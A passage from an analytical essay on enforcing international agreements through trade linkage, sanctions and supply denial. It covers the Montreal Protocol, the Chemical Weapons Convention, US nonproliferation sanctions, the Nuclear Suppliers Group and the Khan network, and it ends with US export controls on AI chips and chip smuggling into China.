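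| Rule and value of trade | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, 12 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, 12 | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, 4 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, 4 | 40% | 75% | 100% |

When one player could impose the link, groups tried it sooner but often failed to make it work, especially when trade was worth little. After 15 of 18 such failures, the group either failed again or gave up the link. Groups under the multilateral rule were slower to start, but they could keep voting until they had enough support. Overall, they earned more than the other groups when trade was worth 4 and about the same when it was worth 12.

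In a third arrangement, a majority chose the link but its supporters could still choose not to contribute, and this did no better than letting one player decide. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority. This supports the case for a minimum participation clause that makes the treaty legally binding once enough states have joined.

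All the players had the same payoffs, however, so the experiment doesn't test the differences between countries that trouble Eichner and Pethig. It also held supporters to their word under the multilateral rule and imposed the trade losses automatically, so it doesn't test the weakest point of the theory, which is whether players would choose to carry out a costly threat.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

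The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the closest real case to Barrett's design. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. Negotiators also planned to extend the ban to products made with the chemicals, but experts found this impractical. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Every country eventually joined. Barrett reported in 2008 that members had never had to impose the restrictions, and credited the threat with changing countries' behaviour. The threat was credible because the restrictions would have prevented leakage.

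The best evidence for the trade ban's effect is a statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite. It found that when some countries ratified early, the trade restriction led others to ratify too, as one would expect if there was a tipping point.

But the ozone treaty had other advantages. Ozone loss threatened to cause many deaths from skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the new ones, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Since the industrial countries had good reason to ban the chemicals anyway, the trade clause probably had little to do with their decision to join. It may have done more to stop production from moving abroad.

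Poorer countries had more reason to hesitate, and they received looser initial limits and money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, which suggests that the money mattered a great deal to both, but the ban on importing the chemicals from non-members also began in 1990, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much each contributed. Barrett argued in 1999 that the main difficulty had become getting rich countries to pay enough to make joining attractive to poor ones.

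The trade ban probably brought some countries in sooner and made leaving less attractive. But compliance was cheap for most countries, and others paid much of the cost for the rest, so the ban's success is weak evidence that one would work on states that would have to give up something they value highly.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on chemical sales

The CWC also restricts trade with non-members, but only in chemicals that could help make weapons. It sorts these into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

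| Schedule | Typical contents | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas and their closest ingredients | Banned since 1997 |
| 2 | Ingredients with some industrial uses | Banned since 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

Members can easily justify this ban, since selling the ingredients of nerve gas to an outsider would endanger them too. But the ban costs an outsider little, because most trade in chemicals involves Schedule 3 or unlisted substances.

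The clause seems to have had some influence in the United States. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect, after American chemical manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The companies gave senators a commercial reason to vote for a treaty that many of them disliked. However, the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required it to give up little more.

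The clause seems to have had only a modest effect elsewhere, because 165 states had signed the convention by the time it took effect, three years before the ban on Schedule 2 sales began. They knew the ban was coming and may have wanted to avoid it, but most had no chemical weapons to give up. Joining was also easier for the major powers because their nuclear and conventional forces left them little need for poison gas. Foreign aid helped too, though the convention has no equivalent of the ozone fund. The United States and European countries helped Russia pay to destroy its stockpile, which was the largest.

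The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions did not bring in the states with the strongest security reasons for staying out. Syria remained outside for 13 years after the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members began. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not members. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, which restrictions on chemical sales are unlikely to affect.

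Syria also illustrates a problem that Barrett raised about climate treaties. If trade restrictions apply only to non-members, a state can escape them by joining and then ignoring the rules. International investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in 2017, more than three years after Syria became a member. Members therefore also have to be willing to restrict trade with other members that break the rules.

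## Using economic dependence to deter weapons programmes

Under the trade clauses of the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, every outsider faced the same penalty. A powerful state can also threaten a single country with the loss of trade, aid or military support if it pursues a weapons programme. The United States has done this since the 1970s, and its record looks poor. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. Matthew Fuhrmann discusses this figure in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which collects reviews of the book and Miller's replies.

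Few countries now start such programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen did so between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did in the following decades.

### Why the threat works best before a programme begins

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat that deters states from starting weapons programmes. States that depend heavily on the United States and believe the threat never start one. The programmes that do begin therefore belong mostly to countries with little to lose, so imposing sanctions on them usually fails. Miller dates this deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Before then, a state could reasonably hope that the United States would not punish it.

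Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to each of two states. One depends on US support and would lose 30 if the United States cut it off. The other depends on that support much less and would lose only 5.

| | Expected loss if sanctions are 20% likely | Expected loss if sanctions are 80% likely | Loss once sanctions are in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent state | 6, so it starts | 24, so it does not start | 30, so it stops |
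| Insulated state | 1, so it starts | 4, so it starts | 5, so it continues |

Sanctions can still stop a programme if the state misjudged them. A dependent state that started when sanctions seemed unlikely has reason to stop once they arrive. Miller explains the South Korean and Taiwanese cases this way, since both programmes began before Congress acted. A state may also underestimate how much sanctions will hurt. An insulated state that was ready to lose 5 might give up if other countries joined the sanctions and raised its loss to 12. Miller thinks this helps explain why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did for a time.

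The threat works only if a state can avoid the penalty by holding back. If the dependent state expects to lose 25 whatever it does, starting a programme adds only 5 to its losses, which is less than the 10 it gains from the bomb. Miller warned in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that Washington had weakened its own threats by punishing countries that had already limited their programmes.

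### Counting the states that never start

Counting only the sanctions that are imposed can make the success rate look much lower. Suppose 20 states are tempted to build a bomb. Fifteen depend on trade with the state threatening sanctions, and they never start. The other five don't depend on it and start programmes, one of which is stopped by sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions gives one success in five attempts, or 20 per cent, but 16 of the 20 states, or 80 per cent, end up with no programme.

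Fuhrmann compares this to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets the police write, without counting the drivers who slowed down. But some drivers would never have sped, and nobody can observe what the 15 states that stayed out would have done without the threat. The 80 per cent figure assumes that the threat deterred all 15. If six of them would have dropped the idea anyway, because of the expense or a change of government, the threat deterred nine and sanctions stopped one, so the policy stopped half of the 20.

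Miller therefore looks at which states start programmes. The 2014 article uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. According to Coe's review, Miller measures dependence by trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. The statistical models compare the years before and after 1976, when the sanctions laws began. After 1976, states that depended more on the United States were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result held when Miller allowed for NPT membership, which also lowered the odds. Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions "largely accounts" for the decline in new programmes.

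That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few programmes. If half of the possible builders depended on the United States and this made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that two states starting programmes later were both not dependent on it. The better evidence is that several dependent states started programmes before the laws and none did afterwards. But the measure of dependence combines trade with military protection, so we can't tell from it whether trade alone would have been enough.

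### Why estimates of success differ so much

Researchers also disagree about how often sanctions work in general. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged that sanctions had succeeded in 40 of 115 cases since 1914, or about a third. Pape re-examined those 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, which puts the rate below 5 per cent. Pape argued that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the demanded concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear.

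Pape's findings differ from those of Hufbauer and colleagues mostly because they defined success differently. Hufbauer and colleagues scored how far the target changed its policy and how much sanctions contributed, so they could credit sanctions that helped a military campaign. Pape counted a success only if no other explanation was more convincing. His rule is better for deciding whether sanctions can replace force, but it may miss cases where sanctions made force or diplomacy more effective.

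Neither count was designed to include threats that worked before sanctions were imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Krustev later assembled a dataset of 888 cases between 1971 and 2000 that includes sanctions that were threatened but never imposed, so a target that gives in immediately can count as a success. Even this dataset omits governments that drop the idea of a weapons programme before anyone threatens them, and Miller's argument depends on cases of this kind.

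Whether sanctions worked also depends on their aim. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, a book review, describes four possible aims: to show disapproval, to deter, to slow a programme down, or to make the target change course. Sanctions that only delay a bomb by five years have slowed the programme without changing the target's course. Jacob (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Restraint*, makes a similar distinction between sanctions that deprive a programme of resources and sanctions that change a government's motives. Jacob studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, and found that sanctions had at times played a significant part in ending programmes.

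Sanctions also inflict relatively small costs on average, according to *Economic Insecurity*, a study by Bernstein, Meyer and colleagues of sanctions from 1920 to the present. A government that badly wants a bomb can probably bear an average sanction, but the states that Miller thinks were deterred faced losing much more.

### Why allies give in more readily than adversaries

The political scientist Daniel Drezner made the general case for hidden successes earlier, in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). He argues that a target that is going to concede has good reason to do so when sanctions are threatened, before it suffers any damage. The targets that are actually sanctioned are therefore the stubborn ones.

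Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), explains why the targets that refuse to concede are so often adversaries. A state that expects more conflict with the country threatening it worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute and invite further demands. An ally has less reason to worry about this. Suppose any target would lose 6 units by conceding and 8 under sanctions. An ally would concede, but an adversary that expects to lose another 4 in later disputes if it concedes would lose 10 in total, so it accepts the sanctions.

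Governments are most willing to impose sanctions on adversaries, against whom sanctions are least effective. Governments have less to lose by punishing an adversary and may welcome the harm to a rival. Sanctioning an ally damages a valuable relationship, so they do it only when the stakes are high.

Both Drezner and Miller would predict that American pressure stops a weapons programme in South Korea but fails in North Korea. Miller's explanation is that North Korea has little American trade or aid to lose, whereas Drezner's argument implies that it would resist even if it had more. It is hard to test which explanation is right, because countries that expect to fight the United States rarely let themselves depend on it. If Drezner is right, building up trade with an adversary would give Washington less leverage than Miller's argument suggests.

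### South Korea and Taiwan

The two clearest successes, in South Korea and Taiwan, began with doubts about American protection. Around 1970 the Nixon administration told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and began to improve relations with China. South Korea responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, and Taiwan sped up one it had recently begun, according to Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*.

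South Korea gave up its planned French plutonium plant in 1976, after the United States made the threat over reactor supplies and the promise about troops that Verdier describes. The following year President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops, which would have removed much of the reassurance, but he shelved the plan in 1979.

Taiwan took longer to stop. In November 1973 its foreign minister assured the American embassy that Taiwan would not acquire a plant for separating plutonium, but by 1976 American officials were again questioning its intentions. Washington, which supplied Taiwan's reactor fuel, pressed it to give up plutonium separation. Taiwan promised to do so and dismantled equipment, but then secretly resumed some of the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington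 made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied plutonium.

Macdonald points out in a review that Taiwan's persistence has more than one possible explanation. Its leaders may not have believed the early American threats, or they may have believed them but carried on because they expected the United States to abandon them anyway or thought they could hide the work. Miller concedes that the book has little direct evidence of what leaders in the target countries were thinking, partly because few of their documents are public.

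Civil nuclear power made both countries easier to threaten. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) challenges the common view that reactors bring a country closer to a bomb. According to a Belfer Center summary of the argument, American intelligence has been less likely to underestimate a weapons programme when the country also had an energy programme, and such a country has more to lose because sanctions usually cut off nuclear supplies. Few countries build reactors for export, so another supplier is hard to find.

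It is difficult to say how much of this success was due to economic pressure. South Korea needed American reactor fuel, but it also needed American soldiers. A security guarantee can reduce a state's need for a bomb while also giving the protector something to take away. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a state without an ally and 3 to a state with one, and that either state would lose 4 if it lost American trade. The threat to cut off trade would then deter only the state with an ally. A study that included only the trade threat would attribute to it a result that also depended on the guarantee.

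Threatening to withdraw an ally's security guarantee is powerful, but if the protector carries out the threat, the abandoned ally has more reason than before to build a bomb. Trade sanctions carry less of this risk.

Taiwan offers a partial test, because its defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980 while it still depended on American trade. Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons work in the 1980s fits the idea that losing a security guarantee makes a bomb more attractive. The shutdown of that work in 1988 is consistent with dependence still giving Washington leverage. But Taiwan also still relied on American weapons, so even this case doesn't separate the effect of trade from the effect of military dependence.

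A clear threat from a protector can evidently be credible without a law behind it. West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions in the 1960s, before Congress passed any sanctions laws. Miller credits a combination of pressure and reassurance. The United States made clear that West Germany could not both build a bomb and keep the alliance, and it gave West Germany a voice in NATO's nuclear planning.

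### Pakistan and the price of other priorities

Pakistan built a bomb even though it received American aid. The United States cut off aid in 1977 and 1978 over Pakistan's plan to buy a French plutonium plant, and France withdrew from the sale. By then Pakistan was also working to enrich uranium, and in April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid again.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. It waived the sanctions and in 1981 agreed a package of economic and military aid worth $3.2 billion. The United States did not cut off most of its aid over the nuclear programme until 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. This was too late to stop Pakistan, which had probably achieved a nuclear weapons capability by the late 1980s.

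In the terms of the earlier example, Pakistan may have had 30 to lose, but if it saw only a 10 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss was 3. Dependence gives no leverage when the stronger state needs the weaker one more urgently for something else. Coe adds that the aid could not reward restraint either, since Pakistan expected to receive it whether or not it stopped its weapons programme. Miller thinks a better offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

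Sarkar's review uses Pakistan to question whether the United States had a general policy against nuclear weapons. Carter also waived the rules so that India could keep receiving nuclear fuel, and Washington stayed publicly silent about a suspected South African test in 1979. Sarkar argues that if enforcement always gives way to larger interests, the policy was selective in practice. Miller accepts the exceptions but replies that before 1964 Washington rarely threatened anyone and even considered helping France, whereas it later used sanctions against its own allies. The exceptions matter for deterrence because other governments can use them to work out when they might receive one.

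### Other explanations for the decline

The sanctions laws came into force at about the same time as several other changes that could have reduced the number of new programmes.

American sanctions probably relied to some extent on Soviet cooperation, since a country that loses American support suffers less if Moscow is willing to replace it. Coe and Vaynman argue that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, so both gained by stopping everyone. Coe thinks Miller neglects this cooperation. Miller's reply is mostly about why American policy changed, which Miller's book attributes to China's nuclear test in 1964. The reply leaves open how far American sanctions relied on Soviet help.

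The NPT came into force in 1970, six years before the sanctions laws. Fuhrmann notes that it would be hard to separate their effects with a statistical model, and suggests that the treaty may have made sanctions easier to justify. Miller answers that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty was not enough by itself to prevent them. This is persuasive evidence about the treaty's early years, but weaker evidence about its effect once nearly every state had joined.

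Since the late 1970s, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme, while several other countries have. Nuclear exporters began to coordinate limits on their sales in the mid-1970s, but Miller doubts that these controls explain the pattern, because they should have affected countries with little economic dependence on the United States at least as much as American allies.

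Perhaps fewer governments wanted a bomb. Miller's *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014) finds that more countries reacted to China's nuclear test than scholars had recently thought. Only India built an arsenal in response, which Miller attributes largely to American efforts to stop the others. This shows that demand was real in the 1960s, but it could still have fallen later as the NPT made nuclear weapons less respectable.

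The political scientist Etel Solingen offers an explanation that is harder to separate from Miller's. She argues that governments which build their economies on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because a bomb would endanger that strategy. Such governments would also score high on dependence, so they might have held back even without a specific American threat. According to Sarkar, Miller replies that his argument goes further because it identifies when sanctions work. The timing partly supports him, since South Korea and Taiwan were already trading heavily when they started their programmes and stopped only under American pressure.

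American pressure probably deterred some dependent states, and the South Korean and Taiwanese cases are hard to explain without it. But how much of the worldwide decline it caused is much less certain than the thesis implies.

### American leverage since the Cold War

The United States now has a smaller share of the world economy than when these policies began. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, report that between 1990 and 2021 the American share of world output, adjusted for prices, fell from 20 to 16 per cent, while China's rose from 3.2 to 19 per cent. The change is greater in nuclear power. Of the 33 foreign-built reactors that had been started since 2000, the United States supplied four, and Russia and China together supplied 19.

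Customers can already use competition between suppliers to resist conditions on nuclear trade. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to make a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium in return for nuclear cooperation. Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions, so the United States settled for a non-binding statement. Iran has also found other buyers for its oil. It sold more to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017, when those sanctions were not in force.

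Anderson and colleagues conclude that the United States will have to offer other countries more to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Their example is the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments of American forces, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. They also argue that American politics has become so polarised that other governments doubt whether one president's promises will outlast the next election.

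Miller is less pessimistic about allies. Doubts about American protection were also serious around 1960 and 1970, but Washington still kept most of its allies from building bombs. France was the main exception, and Miller, like Sagan, thinks it mostly wanted status. Miller expects the United States to keep its leverage over Japan and South Korea because they still rely on it for defence. He thinks the decline is a real danger with adversaries such as Iran, where Washington has to rely on economic pressure and promises to end it.

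Miller's optimism about allies depends on the United States still wanting to reassure them and stop them from building nuclear weapons. In 2024 Miller warned that this might change if Donald Trump won a second term. That term began in January 2025. Opinion polls in South Korea consistently show support for building its own nuclear weapons. If the South Korean government came to believe that American troops would leave anyway, the threat to withdraw them would lose its force, and the trade threat would have to deter a government with a much stronger motive to build a bomb.

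Economic dependence persists, but more of it is now on China. In the first example, the dependent state stood to lose 30. If China were willing to offset three quarters of that loss, the state would lose only 7.5, which is less than the bomb is worth to it, so it would start a weapons programme even if American sanctions were certain. China could make the threat effective again by joining it, but Gibbons (2022) writes in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that China has so far not taken significant steps to support the nonproliferation regime.

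## Withholding the materials and equipment a defector needs

Denial makes a forbidden weapon slower and more expensive to build, because suppliers refuse to sell the materials, equipment or knowledge it requires. Unlike sanctions, which punish a state for pursuing the weapon, denial can hinder even a state that has little trade or aid to lose.

Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a state. It would cost 6 and take five years to build with foreign equipment, or cost 9 and take twelve years without it. The state would build the bomb in both cases, but withholding the equipment would give other governments seven more years to bargain or prepare a response. If withholding it raised the cost to 11, the state would give up. A sanction that cost the state 5 would also bring the total to 11 if the state had foreign equipment, but it would deter the state only if the state expected other governments to impose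 it, whereas withholding equipment raises the cost whatever the state expects.

### When denial works

Denial is easiest when there are few suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a sale, the chance that all refuse is 73 per cent with three suppliers, 48 per cent with seven and 12 per cent with twenty.

The goods must also be hard to copy. Suppose a programme needs three inputs, which the state could learn to make in two, four and nine years, working on all three at once. The programme takes nine years if suppliers withhold only the third input, but four if they withhold only the first two. Export controls therefore cause the longest delay when they cover the input that would take longest to replace.

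Suppliers also have to know where their goods end up. A reactor is hard to move or hide, but a crate of machine parts or computer chips can change hands several times.

Even when there are few suppliers and the product is traceable, each supplier may be tempted to sell. Suppose two countries can each supply a plant that would help a third build a bomb. The sale is worth 3, which the suppliers split if both sell. The bomb harms both suppliers, regardless of who sold the plant.

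| One supplier's choice | Payoff if the other withholds | Payoff if the other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold, bomb does harm of 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sell, bomb does harm of 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Withhold, bomb does harm of 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Sell, bomb does harm of 4 | −1 | −2.5 |

If the harm is 2, the suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs penalties or payments to keep both from selling. If the harm is 4, they are in a stag hunt, and each needs only reassurance that the other will not sell.

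### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for India's nuclear programme. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

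Exporters already had some common rules through the Zangger Committee, which they had formed in 1971. It drew up a "trigger list" of goods that members would sell to states outside the NPT only under IAEA inspection, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains. But the list left out the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the committee nor the NPT. Before the Indian test, American officials had warned that other suppliers might ignore the list if they feared France would undercut them.

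The United States needed France to join a new group of nuclear suppliers, and believed that Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it. French diplomats worried about joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and about being outvoted. Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus. In 1975, seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

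The promise of consensus brought France in but weakened the rules. Under the first guidelines, suppliers were asked to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and had to require IAEA safeguards on listed goods. Because France objected, they did not have to require full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear sites to inspection instead of only the imported plant. The group also left its members' existing disputed deals, such as West Germany's with Brazil, to separate talks.

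Members then disagreed about what to do next, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. It resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how much Iraq had bought. The NSG then adopted full-scope safeguards and added controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Its guidelines are still voluntary, and members have made exceptions for commercial and political reasons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that Russia sold reactor fuel to India, citing safety. In 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope requirement, which gave a nuclear-armed state that had not joined the NPT one of the main benefits of membership in the treaty.

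### The Khan network

The NSG coordinates governments, but many parts for an enrichment plant come from private companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment industry. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s and bought parts abroad for its bomb programme. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through similar connections.

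Pakistan was outside the NSG, and some of the network's workshops and brokers were in countries with weak export laws. A private seller also differs from the governments in the table because it keeps the profit and bears almost none of the harm.

In October 2003, Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. The parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. He confessed on television the following February, though how much Pakistan's leaders had known remains disputed. In April 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt export controls on weapons-related goods. This closed part of the legal gap in export controls, but many governments still lack the staff to enforce them. The network had operated for well over a decade, and Iran and North Korea kept what they had learned from it.

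### Whether foreign help leads to more bombs

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used data on sensitive nuclear transfers, such as help with bomb design or enrichment plants, to study why states provide them. Strategic motives explained the transfers better than financial ones. States were more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help one that was militarily weaker than they were, since a bomb would reduce their advantage. France's help to Israel and China's to Pakistan fit this pattern. Such suppliers are a harder problem than the ones in the table, because they may want the buyer to succeed.

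In a companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that states which received sensitive help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Some of this may be a selection effect, since a state that asks for an enrichment plant may already want a bomb. The evidence on ordinary civil assistance is more mixed. Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that it too encourages proliferation, but Miller disputes this in his work on civil reactors. If both are partly right, suppliers should concentrate on denying enrichment and reprocessing technology and worry less about power reactors.

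Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although 31 countries have had weapons programmes, according to the Belfer Center's *Atomic Marketplace*. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market* that competition between suppliers helps explain why the number is so small. Buyers can play rival suppliers off against each other, but a cartel can shut them out. A summary of Gheorghe's book *Market of Doom* from the distributor Woodslane describes a market that was competitive until 1974, regulated until 1990 and tightly controlled until 2014. China, India and Israel got what they needed in the first period, but suppliers later acted together to refuse Brazil and Iraq.

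Pakistan and North Korea fit this account less well, since both built bombs after suppliers began to cooperate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's effect is also hard to separate from that of the American sanctions laws, as Macdonald notes in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. Denial probably delayed many programmes, but nobody has a good estimate of how many it stopped.

Gheorghe expects suppliers to cooperate less as power spreads among rival states. This would matter even more for AI, where the main supplier and the main buyer are rivals.

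### The supply chain for AI chips

AI chips meet the first two conditions for denial unusually well. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that leading AI chips need. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

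Chips meet the other conditions less well. They are small, and companies can rent them out to users in another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. The suppliers also give up a lot of money. According to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), export restrictions cost Nvidia $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

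The United States introduced its controls to keep a military and economic lead. They don't enforce an international agreement, so China isn't a defector in the sense used for nuclear weapons. But the controls are the best available test of whether governments could deny a state the means to build advanced AI.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The rules have become stricter overall, with several reversals.

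| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls begin on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover more chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing in three tiers of countries and covers the weights (learned parameters) of some advanced models |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with earlier limits, needs a licence |
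| May 2025 | The new administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | Sales to China of the more powerful H200 move from presumed refusal to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | New controls cover remote access, and the Diffusion Rule formally ends |

The January 2026 relaxation came with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that American customers will not face delays, and limits shipments of a chip to China to half of those to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs on the same class of chips at about the same time.

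The November rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries, which the earlier controls did little to stop. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because American officials consider the risk of diversion there high.

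### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, also with a wide range.

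Trade records support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

With this much leakage, the controls fall far short of a ban. On the central estimate, smuggling added about 50% to what China had bought legally or made itself. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls raise the cost of computing even when they fail to stop a shipment.

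### Whether the controls slowed China or pushed it to make its own

The strongest evidence that the controls slow China comes from its chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. American restrictions keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Huawei can finish. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that problems with Huawei's chips delayed training at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer.

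The success of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models with limited computing, also commonly cited as an example of the controls failing, is weak evidence about stricter controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the models used the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American limits. Their success is therefore evidence that those limits were loose and that good engineers can do more with less computing.

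Chinese production has nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $4.73 billion in late 2025, nearly fourteen times what it was nine quarters earlier. The controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided.

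Part of this growth still depends on foreign components. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used circuits made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of it stockpiled and some smuggled. Epoch calculates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's capacity to make the circuits, but chips also need HBM for most AI work.

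China had also wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls can't have caused all of the growth. They probably strengthened an existing policy by making foreign supply look unreliable. Restrictions on finished chips create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many of those customers it can serve. Restricting chips but not equipment would do much more to help China build a rival industry than restricting both.

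Supporters of selling chips to China argue that sales keep its developers dependent on American technology. This works only if Beijing allows the purchases. The Institute for Progress reports that in 2025, after the United States had permitted H20 sales again, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the chip, apparently to promote domestic ones. Sales can also give China more computing power than they prevent it from developing on its own. McGuire calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would exceed China's own output until 2028 or 2029.

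### Weaponized interdependence and retaliation

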